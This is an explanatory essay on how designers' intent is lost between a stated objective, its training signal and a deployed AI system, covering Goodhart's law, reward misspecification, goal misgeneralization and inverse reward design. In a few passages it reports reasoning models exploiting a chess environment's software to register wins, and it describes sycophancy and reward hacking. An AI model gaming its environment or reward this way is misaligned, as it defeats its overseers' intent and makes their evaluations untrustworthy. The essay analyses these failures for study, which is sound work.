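# Goal specification and the loss of designers' intent in AI systems

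## Designer intent and the steps between it and a running system

Designer intent is what the people who build an AI system want it to do, and why. It reaches the finished system only indirectly. Engineers write down part of it, turn part of what they wrote into examples or scores, train a model on those, and hand the model to an organisation that adds its own instructions.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe three levels at which one can state a system's objective. The ideal specification is a complete description of what the designers want, such as having a robot move a mug across a room within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what they build in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Korinek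 and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, start from the economics of delegation and argue that problems arise in the steps between levels: people have to work out their own goal, convey it, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions.

Both schemes end with the system's behaviour. For a commercial system, it helps to distinguish six steps: what the designers want, the stated objective, the training signal, the learned objective, the deployed configuration, and what the operators know. Different people are usually responsible for different steps, and the designers' intent can be lost at any of them.

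### One purpose through six steps

Suppose a software firm builds a refund assistant for a railway company. The designers want passengers whose trains ran late to get the money the railway owes them, because the old paper form was so tedious that many people gave up. That reason is part of the designers' intent, and it would settle some later questions, such as whether the assistant should mention refunds to a passenger who only asked why the train was late.

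The designers then write down an objective: "Resolve refund queries quickly and politely." A stated objective can be a formula, a metric or, as here, a sentence. This one omits the tedious form and the idea of money owed, so a polite refusal within thirty seconds would satisfy it.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the model to enormous amounts of data, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model to a particular use. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns a number to each outcome or answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The system's policy is the resulting rule for choosing an answer in each situation.

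Nobody can write a formula for a good refund conversation, so developers often train on human preferences instead. People called labelers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Training therefore optimizes an estimate of what those particular labelers would have picked, not the stated objective itself.

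In the railway case, the labelers see two replies on a screen and choose the clearer and friendlier one. They have no timetable or fare rules, so they cannot tell whether the amount is right, and their choices do not reflect correctness. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies that found this general kind of mismatch between labelers' judgments and researchers' intentions. It also describes a remedy that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. The researchers labelled a small sample themselves and screened labelers by how far they agreed with it. This removes careless labelers, but it would not solve the railway's problem if the researchers had no fare rules either.

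The learned objective is the goal that best describes what the trained system actually pursues. The refund assistant may have learned to end conversations on friendly terms. If most of the practice conversations involved simple claims and satisfied passengers, ending the conversation that way and settling the claim would have looked the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One company's customer-service chatbot may well run on another company's model. The company that deploys the chatbot chooses its settings and tools, such as access to a timetable database, and can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*,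 note that these instructions take precedence over what the user types and that a developer or deployer can change them instantly, without retraining the model. The system prompt and the conversation share the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. Anything outside that window can influence an answer only through its effect on the model's weights during training.

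During a strike, a manager at the railway adds a line to the system prompt: "Do not discuss delays caused by industrial action." The manager adds it because the company's lawyers have not yet decided whether such delays qualify for a refund, but does not include that reason in the prompt.

Two years later the manager has left and the lawyers have long since decided. At this last step, the railway can observe the system's behaviour but has to guess its purpose. The support team notices that the assistant turns away questions about strikes and assumes the model is bad at them. Neumann and colleagues point out that users can make the same error, mistaking the effects of a prompt they cannot see for traits of the model.

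### Under-specified, lost and opaque objectives

An objective is under-specified when it fits several intentions that would require different actions in some situation. For example, "Resolve refund queries quickly" fits both a company that wants to refund its passengers and one that wants to get rid of them. These intentions require different actions when a valid claim takes a long time to check.

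Knowledge of an objective is lost when the people responsible for a system, or their successors, can no longer say what some part of it was for. Often nobody wrote down the reasons or kept them up to date, a condition that the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls intent debt.

An objective is opaque to operators when the people who run the system cannot find out what it is, even if somebody else knows. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe how this happens with language models. Providers, deployers and users each add instructions to a single "prompt stack" without being able to see all of one another's constraints, and most providers keep their system prompts confidential. Some of this opacity is deliberate, because providers want to protect proprietary information and make their safeguards harder to get around.

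These failures can occur separately. The software firm might keep every memo and the railway might read them all, while the assistant still steers passengers towards a cheerful goodbye, because a record of what people meant doesn't change the model's weights. Conversely, an assistant may pay every claim correctly even though nobody at either company can explain one of the lines in its prompt. It will probably keep doing so until circumstances change, and then no one will know whether the line still serves a purpose.

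Loss and opacity can also occur separately. The firm's designers may leave and take their knowledge with them while the railway still has the handover document, or the firm may keep excellent records and show them to no one. If no record survives anywhere, both occur.

The failures make each other worse. A vague objective does less damage while its author can still answer questions about it, and forgetting the reason for an objective matters less if its wording allows only one reading.

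### Wrongly stated, or correctly stated and wrongly learned

If an assistant ends conversations pleasantly without paying anyone, the fault could lie in the objective it was given or in what it learned from training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term goal misspecification when the training objective fails to capture what people intended, and goal misgeneralization when a system learns a goal that appears correct during training but proves wrong in use. Its example of misgeneralization is a game-playing agent that receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The specification is sound, because this is exactly what the designers want. In training, however, collecting the coin nearly always coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head there. When the two no longer coincide, it still heads for the end of the level instead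 of the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the mechanism in standard machine learning terms. Training selects a function *f*<sub>θ</sub>, with weights θ, according to its score on the training data. Two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well on that data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random initial weights. A correct reward therefore does not guarantee that the model learns the intended goal.

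Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only when a system is capable of the intended task in the new situation, with at most a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal. A robot that gets stuck in a corner has failed to generalize, but it has not misgeneralized a goal.

Their behavioural definition also does not require the system to want anything. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the network contains any representation of the goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which gave the distinction between training objectives and learned objectives its present form, assumes more. It concerns "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that themselves optimise for an objective represented inside them. The behavioural definition is easier to apply because an investigator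 only needs to watch what the system does, but several goals may fit the same behaviour, so a system need not have one identifiable learned objective.

The two errors are also harder to separate than the coin example suggests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes incorrect training inputs from flawed "cognition" in the model, and says the two may not separate clearly. One of its cases is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own views, which is a bad input. The model may also contain a part that infers the user's opinion and adjusts the answer to match, which is flawed cognition. Both can be true of the same answer. The refund assistant probably has both errors too, given the vague sentence at the start and the practice passengers who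 were too easily pleased.

The distinction is still worth keeping because the two errors are found in different ways. A careful reader can catch a badly stated goal before training begins, but finding a wrongly learned goal requires putting the system in a situation where the goals it might have learned lead to different actions.

### Specification and validation

Systems engineers distinguish between stating what a system should do and checking that this is what people need. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses "specification" to mean a specific definition of the desired behaviour. Validation means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). Verification means ensuring that the system meets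 its specification ("did I build the system right?"). The *Singapore Consensus* warns that usage of these terms varies. For example, Rudner and Toner use "revealed specification" to mean a system's observed behaviour, which would not count as a specification under the *Singapore Consensus* definition.

A tester who measures the refund assistant's speed and politeness will find that it meets its written objective, so it passes verification. The fault appears only when someone asks passengers whether they received their money. That question is part of validation because the written objective doesn't cover it.

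*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the alignment problem as the gap between what people really want and the stand-in on which a system trains. For some tasks, the gap almost closes. The paper gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where the criterion and the desired outcome are the same if a sound proof checker decides success. In contrast, people want a car to drive "safely and comfortably", and nobody knows how to express that fully as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose breaking such an intention into many specific requirements, each with its own measure, range of situations and acceptable threshold, and then testing the system on requirements that were not used in its training. This looks more tractable than searching for one perfect formula, but it does not remove the need for validation. They acknowledge that choosing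 requirements that faithfully capture the intention remains an open challenge.

### Whose intent

The preferences that shape a model can come from several groups of people, though the discussion so far has treated "the designers" as a group with one mind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper presenting InstructGPT, describes whose preferences went into that model. Labelers wrote demonstrations and compared outputs. Researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, some of which reflected what the customers' own users found valuable. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Asking a single person would not fully solve the problem either, because, as the *Singapore Consensus* observes, one individual's preferences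 shift with time and context and sometimes contradict each other.

After release, deployers and users bring their own purposes to a system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines the operator, or deployer, as the organisation that configures an agent (an AI system that can take actions as well as produce text), selects its models and tools, sets its policies and assumes operational responsibility. Users form a separate layer, and an operator may prohibit what a user requests. Yet the scheme treats the user as the source of legitimate authority, so every action should trace back to something a person delegated. In the prompt stack that Neumann, Sargeant and Singh describe, users' instructions have the lowest priority. The two orderings are compatible, because the prompt stack determines which instruction prevails, while the authorization scheme determines what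 entitles the system to act. But they suggest different answers to the question of whom the system is for.

Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if they are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. A recommendation system that increases engagement on a social network, as its owner wished, but also increases political polarization is directly aligned but not socially aligned. For simplicity, they use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these could be separate parties. With the refund assistant they are separate, and the simplification hides differing interests. The firm wants a satisfied client, the railway may want a small refund bill, and the passenger wants the money.

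The choice among these intentions also determines what counts as a failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the developers' intent. Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against that intent, and misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses the system to cause harm against it. By this standard, a railway that quietly configured the assistant to discourage valid claims would be misusing it. If the railway had instead ordered an assistant designed to discourage valid claims, and the developer had agreed to build it, using it that way would not be misuse, although passengers would lose the same money.

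## Stating an objective, and what the statement leaves out

Once a team has decided whose purpose a system should serve, someone has to turn that purpose into an objective that training can use. This objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. In an example from *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a team that encodes "drive safely" as always ceding the right of way may end up with a car that never turns at a busy intersection.

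A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the outcome wanted, in words that do not mention any measure.
2. Choose a measure.
3. List what the measure leaves out.
4. Add penalties or constraints for the omissions that matter.
5. Search for behaviour that would score well and still defeat the purpose, and return to step 3 with whatever turns up.

Teams easily skip the first step because they often already have a measure. Shen and colleagues discuss World Economic Forum guidelines that advise governments buying AI systems to describe their problem clearly before they specify a solution. A buyer who does this may discover that the original request addressed a symptom rather than its cause.

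### A help desk that closes tickets

Suppose a company wants an automated help desk to solve its customers' problems. The company chooses to minimize the mean time to close a ticket, because its software already records that number. Policy A takes 30 minutes per ticket, and 10% of its tickets reopen because the problem came back. Policy B takes 2 minutes, and 50% reopen. Judged only by closing time, B is better by 28 minutes, so training would push the system towards B.

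The obvious fix is to add a penalty of *k* minutes for each reopened ticket. A then averages 30 + 0.1*k* minutes and B averages 2 + 0.5*k*. A has the lower average only if 0.4*k* exceeds 28, which means *k* must be greater than 70.

The value of *k* is an exchange rate between reopened tickets and minutes of work, and the company should estimate it from the burden a reopened ticket puts on everyone involved. If the team instead raises *k* until A wins, the formula only records a preference the team already had and gives no guidance about policies nobody has considered.

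Policy C is one of those. It also takes 2 minutes, but its replies are so discouraging that most customers give up, and only 5% of tickets reopen. Its cost is 2 + 0.05*k*.

| Penalty *k* (minutes) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | 37 | 37 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 52 | 7 |
| 200 | 50 | 102 | 12 |

No value of *k* penalizes C for customers who give up, because they never reopen a ticket. Raising the penalty makes the problem worse, because C's advantage over A, 28 + 0.05*k*, grows with *k*.

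No change of weight will help, so the company needs a new measurement. It could ask a random sample of customers two weeks later whether their problem was solved. Suppose 60% of C's customers say no, against 5% of A's, and the company adds *m* minutes for each unsolved problem. With *k* at 100, A's total is 40 + 0.05*m* and C's is 7 + 0.6*m*, so A has the better (lower) total once *m* exceeds 60. The company would still have to account for customers who ignore the survey.

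### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the usual wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law isn't specific to machines. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. It began storing trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

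Several different mechanisms can produce this result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, summarize four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished, and all four could affect the help desk:

- Choosing the policy with the best score partly selects for luck, such as a run of easy tickets.
- Optimization can push the measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. A drop from 40 minutes to 30 may reflect better work, while a drop to 2 almost certainly doesn't.
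- Acting on the measure can break its link with the goal. Simple problems close quickly, but closing a ticket quickly does not make the problem simple.
- Other people adapt, for instance by splitting one complaint into five short tickets.

A more accurate measurement would not necessarily help. Shen and colleagues cite healthcare algorithms whose unbiased predictions of patients' costs served as a proxy for how ill the patients were. Less money was spent on minority groups because they had less access to care, so the proxy could understate their illness even when every cost prediction was right. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Human-Proxy Gap" and separates it from prediction error. A model may predict its target well, and the system may optimize that target successfully, even though the target captures only part of what users want.

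Mismatches of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Rudner and Toner contrast them with simulated robots that exploit bugs in a physics engine, a problem engineers usually notice before release. Amazon wanted a tool to identify strong job applicants, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the tool rated applicants by their similarity to past employees. Amazon's engineers discovered only after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

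### Why nobody can finish the list

Adding the survey to the help desk's objective closed one gap but created another, and the economics of contracts suggests that this will keep happening. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and answer. Nobody can write such a contract, because real uses produce more situations than anyone can list, and people struggle to translate their values into a reward function even for the situations they foresee.

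Contracts between people are incomplete too, but most of them work. Legal scholars explain that this is because courts read implied terms into contracts and both sides know from custom what is reasonable. A human help-desk worker whose manager says "keep it quick" understands that the manager does not want customers driven away, and expects consequences if the manager finds out that this has happened. A system that optimizes only the formula has no such background to supply what the formula leaves out.

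The comparison is less exact for language models, which have absorbed many human norms from text. An objective written in prose can draw on those norms in a way that a formula cannot. But a model that has learned a norm may not act on it. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers instructed reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models had inferred that they could not beat the engine legally, they often exploited flaws in the software environment to register a win, and ignorance of the rules of chess is unlikely to explain this.

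Ordinary instructions lose information in the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind. The prompt leaves out requirements the user took for granted, as well as the alternatives the user rejected and why. Because of these omissions, a system can satisfy the prompt without doing what the user wanted.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* presents a theorem by Skalse and colleagues as showing that a proxy is safe from hacking only if it or the true objective is constant, so every useful proxy has exploits. That version is too strong, because a proxy equal to the true objective multiplied by a positive number ranks all policies as the true objective does, so no policy can raise one while lowering the other. Whether a proxy can be hacked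 also depends on which policies are available. If the help desk's software could carry out only A or B, a penalty of 100 minutes would rank them correctly and C would be irrelevant.

### How experts write rewards

People who write objectives for reinforcement learning mostly work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at the reward functions for their self-driving systems. Researchers replied about eight publications, and in every case they had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the system drove acceptably. Of the ten papers that the study examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function and the related settings, so readers of the other nine could not tell exactly what problem the car had learned to solve.

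In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues investigated the harm this habit does. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. The agent's true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward function.

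Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best possible policy under it differed significantly from what the expert wanted, and 68% overfitted their reward function to the algorithm or settings they had chosen. In separate computational experiments, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for the same kind of grid and found that a reward function's rank under one set of training conditions was a poor predictor of its rank under another.

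They trace some of the errors to a misunderstanding of rewards. Experts tended to treat a reward as a grade for each situation and action, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed and 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty. These grades look sensible because being fed is better. But an agent that keeps drinking at the water collects nearly 0.9 at every step, and may end up with a higher total than an agent that makes long trips between food and water and is sometimes thirsty on the way.

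Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. The results are still worrying because the experts knew the true score and could state it in one line, an advantage product teams rarely have. Booth and colleagues also see the results as support for methods that treat a written reward as evidence of the designer's goal rather than the goal itself.

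Language models now do some of the work of stating objectives. Typically, a language model writes a reward function as code, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the code based on how the policy performed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind on simulated robot tasks. The researchers withhold each task's "reference reward" from the methods and use it to grade the resulting policies.

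High rewards were poor evidence that a robot was doing what people would want. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the reference reward itself was at fault, not only the odd solutions that training had found. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

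The study was small, with two raters who were both authors, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the scripted policies do not depend much on anyone's taste. The raters' visual judgments of completion tracked the benchmark score fairly well on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but poorly on the assistive-care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that a video doesn't show.

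### Objectives that fit the data in more than one way

Improving the formula does not remove every gap, because training applies it to a limited set of situations, which many different functions may fit equally well. In an example from Maier and colleagues, a vision model that learns to recognize insects from natural photographs may associate foliage with insects, and then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. The objective of labeling insects correctly was fine, but the photographs left it under-specified.

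In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem using models that scored equally well on held-out tests, which use data set aside from training, but performed differently on stress tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. Held-out tests cannot distinguish such models because the test data come from the same source as the training data. If every test photograph also has foliage, the model that relies on foliage passes.

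The coin game described earlier is an example of the same problem in a system that acts. Nobody could have told from the training levels alone which goal the agent had learned.

The help desk assistant could fail like this even with a perfect formula. If restarting the computer solved nearly every problem in its training tickets, the assistant might learn to recommend a restart for every complaint. Adding a penalty to the formula would not correct this, because the assistant already scores very well on those tickets. The team would have to add tickets that a restart does not solve.

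Maier and colleagues expect some inputs to keep causing such failures no matter how large models and datasets become, because no finite sample reproduces the whole world. That seems right in general, but a team cannot use it to predict how often failures will occur or how much damage they will do.

### Does every gap matter?

Maier and colleagues make a much broader claim as well: in realistic conditions, training never produces a system that fully satisfies its stated objective, however good the statement is. Let *L* be the average error in the real world. Compare four functions: the best one possible (*f*<sub>best</sub>), the best that the chosen network can represent (*f*<sub>net</sub>), the one in that network that fits the training objective best (*f*<sub>data</sub>), and the one that training actually delivers (*f*<sub>out</sub>). The total shortfall is then a sum of three parts:

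*L*(*f*<sub>out</sub>) − *L*(*f*<sub>best</sub>) = [*L*(*f*<sub>out</sub>) − *L*(*f*<sub>data</sub>)] + [*L*(*f*<sub>data</sub>) − *L*(*f*<sub>net</sub>)] + [*L*(*f*<sub>net</sub>) − *L*(*f*<sub>best</sub>)]

The first bracketed term is optimization error, which arises because training stops before it finds the best fit. The second is estimation error, which comes from having limited data. The third is approximation error, which comes from the network's limited size. The paper argues that in practice none of these is zero, so the objective is never fully met.

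The derivation mistakenly treats all three parts as zero or positive, but optimization error can be negative. Engineers often stop training early because the resulting model does better in the real world than one that fits the data as closely as possible. The conclusion still follows, because the total can never be smaller than the approximation error. It does not hold for every task, since an algorithm can compute the best policy exactly for a small grid with known rules, but the paper claims it only for realistic conditions.

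So the claim is probably true of nearly every system in use, which makes it weak evidence of danger. A spam filter that misfiles one message in a million also fails to satisfy its objective. To connect imperfection to harm, Maier and colleagues rely on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka.

A candidate system's score can be modeled as its true value plus an error. Optimizing harder means keeping only candidates with higher scores. The outcome depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often. If true value does, the top scorers are mostly good systems and optimization remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scorers are increasingly the candidates with the largest errors. In the worst case, the expected true value falls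 without limit. These results have been proved for particular families of probability distributions.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can know the tails in advance. They call the harmful case a plausible default and want a limit on how far developers optimize such systems. This is the weakest step in the paper, because ignorance of the tails is not evidence that they are bad. Their supporting argument is that the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained, which makes the harmful case plausible but not necessarily typical. People can also judge particular outcomes without a formula for their goal, so a team can gather some evidence about where a proxy fails, though rare disasters will be hard to sample. If nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, developers also can't be sure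 that a given limit comes early enough.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that objectives are incomplete, but argue that a difference between the stated objective and people's real standards is a defect only if optimizing the objective can select behaviour that those standards rule out. Even then, permissions or other safeguards may stop the system from carrying out that behaviour.

They also bound the damage. Suppose the stated objective and the true standard differ by at most ε on a common scale for every available policy. The policy that scores highest on the stated objective falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2ε, because at worst the objective undervalues the best policy by ε and overvalues the chosen one by ε. If the help desk's formula were within 5 minutes per ticket of the true figure for every policy, the company could lose at most 10 minutes per ticket by relying on it.

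"For every available policy" is a demanding condition. The formula with only a reopening penalty might be close to the truth for A and B, but it is very inaccurate for C, so the bound gives no protection. A small average error isn't enough either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, published in 2025, shows that a learned reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy that does badly by the true reward, mainly because optimization moves the policy into situations that were rare in the data, where the reward model may be much less accurate.

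The two positions are less opposed than they look. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that incompleteness alone proves little, and a team should apply their test. But hardly anyone could establish a useful bound across all the policies of a system with a very wide range of possible actions, which is the concern behind Maier and colleagues' argument. A proxy therefore needs testing under the same optimization pressure it will face in use, as Sienicki and Sienicki themselves conclude. The help desk's team would have to examine the policies produced by training the system to maximize the score, not just the earlier ones.

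### Signs that an objective is good enough

Shen and colleagues list "metrics for metrics", measures of how well a technical objective matches a policy goal, as an open problem for most kinds of AI system. A team therefore has to judge the match from several imperfect signs.

One is that the team can give specific answers to two questions Rudner and Toner recommend asking about any system: what objective did someone specify, and what perverse behaviour could optimizing it encourage? A description of policy C would be a specific answer to the second question, unlike "it might game the metric." Scripting the suspected behaviour and scoring it, as the researchers did with the backward-hopping robot, takes little effort and requires no training.

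Another good sign is that the objective ranks behaviours as the people concerned do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a person's preferences among behaviours with those implied by a reward function. The metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The comparison should include behaviour produced by optimizing the objective hard, because a reward function that correctly ranks A above B may still rank an unwanted behaviour, C, above both.

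Some tests should stay outside the objective. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers judged the results by seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping, and deliberately kept these criteria out of the reward. If the reward had included them, a low violation count would have shown only that the system had optimized what it was given. For the help desk, the team could set aside for testing a group of tickets that a restart does not solve.

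The preferred behaviour should also stay the same when the numbers change slightly. The choice between A and B switches at 70 minutes, so if the company thinks a reopened ticket amounts to a loss of between 60 and 90 minutes, the choice depends on a number that nobody can defend. The findings of Booth and colleagues suggest also retraining with a different algorithm or different settings, to check that the reward works beyond the combination it was tuned on.

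How much searching is enough depends on what the system can do. If the assistant only drafts replies, the human who approves them can reject a discouraging one before a customer reads it, but if the assistant closes tickets by itself, policy C can run for months. The company should therefore repeat the search before it gives the assistant that power, even if the objective has not changed.

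## Reading a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted

Designers cannot list everything their objective leaves out, so a system that follows it literally will eventually meet a situation they never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the system instead treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

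"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function covers dirt and grass, the terrain she has in mind. It omits lava because she never expected any, so the omission is not evidence that she would let the robot drive through it.

People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow this idea from linguistics, where interpreting a phrase pragmatically means considering what else the speaker could have said.

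### Working back from the written reward

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward function if it produces behaviour in the training world that is good by the designer's own, unwritten standard.

To make this precise, describe a route by its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a route's reward is the weighted sum. Let *w* be the true weights, *v* the weights the designer wrote, and *M* the training world. Let φ(*v*) be the average feature totals of the routes the robot takes when it optimizes *v* in *M*. The likelihood of the written reward is then

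P(*v* | *w*, *M*) = exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

The product *w*·φ(*v*) is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the designer's assumed competence. At β = 0 she picks a reward function at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best.

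Suppose the training world has two routes to the target, one of six steps on dirt and one of four steps that includes two grass cells. Each step lowers a route's value by 1. Alice can write a reward that penalizes grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that ignores grass, which sends it across the lawn. She writes the one that penalizes grass. If each grass cell lowers a route's value to her by a further 2, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the lawn route −8. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is still worth −6, but the lawn route is worth −4. By the formula, her choice is *e*<sup>2β</sup> times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Starting from even odds, the probability that she minds grass stays at 50% for β = 0, and rises to 73% for β = 0.5, 88% for β = 1 and 98% for β = 2.

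Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each set of true weights given what the designer wrote:

P(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

*Z*(*w*) has to stay in the formula because it differs between hypotheses. Without it, a hypothesis that added 100 points to every possible route would make any written reward look like an excellent choice, because nothing would cancel the extra points.

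In the grass example *Z*(*w*) has two terms, but a real designer could write infinitely many reward functions. Each term also requires solving a planning problem, because φ depends on what the robot would do under that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore try two approximations. The first sums over a finite sample of reward functions. The second sums over possible routes instead of rewards, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from behaviour. The system computes how the robot would behave under the written reward in the training world, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers the weights from it.

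### A short route across lava

One hypothesis is that lava is harmless, and another is that each lava cell subtracts 10 from a route's value. No route in Alice's training world crosses lava, so each route has the same value under both hypotheses. Her written reward is therefore equally likely under both at any β, and their prior odds don't change.

In deployment, the robot can take a 4-step route that crosses one lava cell or an 8-step route that avoids lava. A robot that follows the reward literally takes the short route, because its reward is −4 rather than −8. If the robot instead gives probability *p* to the hypothesis that entering lava carries a penalty of 10, the short route has an expected reward of −4 − 10*p*, and the robot takes the safe route when *p* exceeds 0.4.

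The written reward gives no information about lava, so *p* comes entirely from the prior. The method contributes by identifying which weights the evidence does not determine.

Maximizing expected reward also makes little use of that information. At *p* = 0.3, the robot would drive across the lava, exactly as if it knew that the penalty was 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst case across the sample is best. This planner compares −14 with −8 and takes the detour, provided that at least one sampled hypothesis penalizes lava. At *p* = 0.3, a sample of ten would contain no such hypothesis about 3% of the time.

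The planner can look for the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it worked better in preliminary tests. If a route crosses two unfamiliar kinds of terrain, the whole-route version can penalize both only if a single sampled set of weights does, while the stepwise version can take each penalty from a different set.

The planner also needs a reference point to compare routes against. Adding a constant to every feature leaves the ranking of routes under any one hypothesis unchanged, but it can change which route has the best worst case. The average features from the training world worked best as the reference point. With this choice, a robot in unfamiliar terrain falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training.

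### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. The baseline robot optimized the written reward literally. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which a robot entered a lava cell.

In two of the four conditions, the robot had features that directly indicated the type of terrain. The first tested side effects, using a lava feature that never appeared in training. The second tested reward hacking, using two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would drive to the lava.

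The other two conditions were harder because the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer had no lava indicator and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one condition, a linear reward was fitted directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward applied to the label.

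Robots that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, even when they worked from raw observations with no category for lava. Every method did much worse when the robot relied on a classifier. The classifier had only three labels, none of them for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell on the map as a target.

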